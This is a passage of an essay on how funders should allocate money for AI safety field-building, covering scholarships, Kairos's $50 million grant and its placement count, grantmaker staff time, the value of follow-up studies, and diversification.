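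Other critics doubted that the money would change much, because good candidates in machine learning seldom lack funding and even students with private scholarships usually have to work on something their supervisor finds exciting. One critic thought money accounted for perhaps 15 percent of what the Oxford scholarships achieved. Supporters replied that they proposed at most three scholarships a year, only for students without other funding, and that students could choose supervisors who already cared about safety. To avoid attracting only students everyone else had rejected, a funder could require a place at a top-ten university.

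That requirement would remove many weak applicants, but students with such a place are also the most likely to have a stipend already. The plan works best for students who have a place in a good department but no funding, or whose stipend ties them to another topic. A funder could ask for offer letters and count how many applicants fit either description before setting up a scheme.

### Kairos and the \$50 million

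Kairos (2026) announced that it had raised \$50 million from Coefficient Giving to cover two years, one of the funder's largest commitments to building the AI safety field. This is about 56 times as large as an earlier grant for supporting university groups, which was \$886,285 according to Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project*.

In the same announcement, Kairos reports that a "shallow retrospective" found around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. Staff had an AI agent search for everyone in their records, then checked each match by hand. They call the count conservative, and it probably is, since a search like this misses people with little public information. Kairos doesn't say how many people it searched for. Because it took over two of its programmes from others, the records may also include people who took part before it ran them.

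Kairos attributes a large fraction of the 80 mainly to its own work, partly because many had dealt with no other AI safety programme. No other programme can take credit for those people, but some might have entered the field without any programme. Suppose half of the 80, or 40 people, would not otherwise have entered. If the funder's bar were \$500,000 per added person, the new grant would have to add 100 people in two years, two and a half times as many. That is conceivable for an organisation that has grown from 3 to 12 staff since January and expects 18 by the end of the year, but success at a small scale is weak evidence about the return on spending so much more.

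The funder may have had reasons beyond that count for giving \$50 million. Much of the money will go to new work, such as an incubator and a team for urgent projects, which had no record to examine. Kairos also says that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team substantially shaped its plans. The funder therefore knows far more about Kairos than outsiders do, but people who helped design a plan aren't the best judges of whether it worked.

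According to the announcement, Kairos also now thinks its most promising people take about five to nine months to start having an impact, rather than the one to three years it previously estimated. This would change the timing figures. At a 20 percent discount rate, a fall from two years to seven months makes the same work worth about 37 percent more. But for SPAR, the new estimate covers roughly the top tenth of participants, whom Kairos chose because they looked most promising, so a funder shouldn't apply the faster time to everyone.

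### When staff time runs short

Funders have to divide staff time as well as money. In a notice for grantmaking jobs in 2026, Coefficient Giving says a new member of its AI teams would probably direct more than \$30 million in the first year, and could plausibly direct over \$100 million. It expected Good Ventures, its main funding partner, to provide about \$1 billion in AI grants that year. When a strong candidate declines, the organisation often hires nobody, which may delay millions of dollars in grants by another year.

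An occasional grant evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted this. He thought five organisations he could name, including MATS, could each use another \$10 million well. Temporary evaluators at his fund allocated millions after a month or two of work, so he concluded that either the job was fairly easy or the fund was doing it badly. The Coefficient Giving manager who wrote the notice replied that a group may want money from other donors, may be unable to use more money well enough to meet the funder's standard, may have had a grant too recently for another review, or may still be waiting in the queue. He added that new staff would spend much of their time finding gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer than judging applications.

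The outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund thinks spending billions well depends more on the field's ability to notice important ideas that others have missed than on evaluators' hours. This is compatible with the view that evaluators' hours are the biggest obstacle if the scarce grantmakers are the ones who can notice such ideas. In that case, hiring more people to read applications would help only a little.

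A shortage of staff time changes which route a funder should prefer. Suppose it takes 50 hours to check ten upskilling grants totaling \$330,000, and 100 hours to check one \$3 million fellowship grant. Using the middle values above, the upskilling grants add 0.35 research years, or 0.007 per hour of staff time, and the fellowship adds 6.6, or 0.066 per hour. Even if the upskilling grants were three times as good per dollar as the fellowship, they would still add less per hour. A large foundation can therefore be right to leave them to a small fund, although a small donor with spare time may find them the best use of time and money.

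Small funds are also limited in how much money they can move. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former chair, records that the fund went from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023. Those 263 grants totaled only \$9.1 million, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving expects one new hire to move.

### What a follow-up study is worth

Better evidence costs money that could pay for more places, so a funder should ask how likely the evidence is to change a decision. Suppose a funder with \$10 million thinks a fellowship has a 60 percent chance of raising entry by 20 points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by only 5. The fellowship would return 2.2 research years per \$1 million in the first case and 0.55 in the second, while another route reliably returns 1.2.

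Without more evidence, the funder should choose the fellowship, which adds 0.6 × 22 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 15.4 years in expectation. Now suppose a near-miss study gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whichever answer is right, and the funder moves the money if the result is bad:

- The study correctly supports the fellowship 48 percent of the time, and the money adds 22 years.
- It wrongly supports the fellowship 8 percent of the time, and the money adds 5.5 years.
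- It counts against the fellowship 44 percent of the time, and the other route adds 12 years.

The average is 16.3 years, a gain of about 0.9. Buying another 0.9 years at the fellowship's expected return would cost roughly \$570,000, so a study with an assumed cost of \$100,000 would be well worth it. With a budget of \$1 million, the same study would be worth \$57,000, and the donor should skip it or share the cost. The break-even budget is about \$1.8 million.

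\$100,000 is 0.2 percent of a \$50 million grant. Coefficient Giving's careers team has already paid for something similar. One of its 28 grants helps the ODI Fellowship, which places economists in the governments of poorer countries, measure its long-term effect on careers and institutions. The team also found that applicants tracked their results in very different ways, and is considering a project to set clearer standards.

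A study has no value if no result would change how the funder divides the money. In the example, if the other route returned only 0.5, the fellowship would be better even in the bad case, and the funder might as well spend the \$100,000 on fellowship places. Waiting for an answer can also lose more research than the answer adds. At a 20 percent discount rate, holding back the whole \$10 million for 18 months would lose about 4.4 research years and gain 0.9. The funder should either look up old applicants, which takes weeks, or keep making grants while a longer study runs and use the results in the next round.

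### When to spread the money

A donor with \$50,000 usually has too little to reduce the returns of any route, so a donor who wants to do the most good in expectation should give everything to the option they think is best, however uncertain it is. Splitting the money equally between four routes would move three-quarters of it to options the donor thinks are worse. Someone without time to choose can give to a fund, though funds need checking too. Giving What We Can says it will use its own evaluations to decide where donations to its Risks and Resilience Fund go from October 2026.

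A large funder should spread its money between routes because returns fall as a route receives more. A funder with \$10 million might fill every good place in a fellowship and have \$4 million left that would do more for doctoral students, even if it is sure that the average fellow is the better investment. A funder that is unsure which route is better has a further reason to spread its money if it can learn from the results. Funding two routes at once, with the same follow-up for both, lets it compare them and see which deserves more money next time.

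Spreading money across more grants within a route helps protect a funder from bad luck. If one in ten grants to new organisations succeeds, a new fund that makes ten grants has about a one in three chance that none will succeed, and its donors might close it before its strategy has been fairly tested. With twenty grants, the chance falls to about one in eight.

Funders also need to leave some money unassigned to any known route, so that they can fund ideas they haven't thought of. Before its careers call, Coefficient Giving estimated a 25 percent chance of receiving more than 40 applications and expected to spend about \$5 million. It received 474 applications. Many of the strongest came from outside the effective altruism movement, including several from organisations the staff had never considered.
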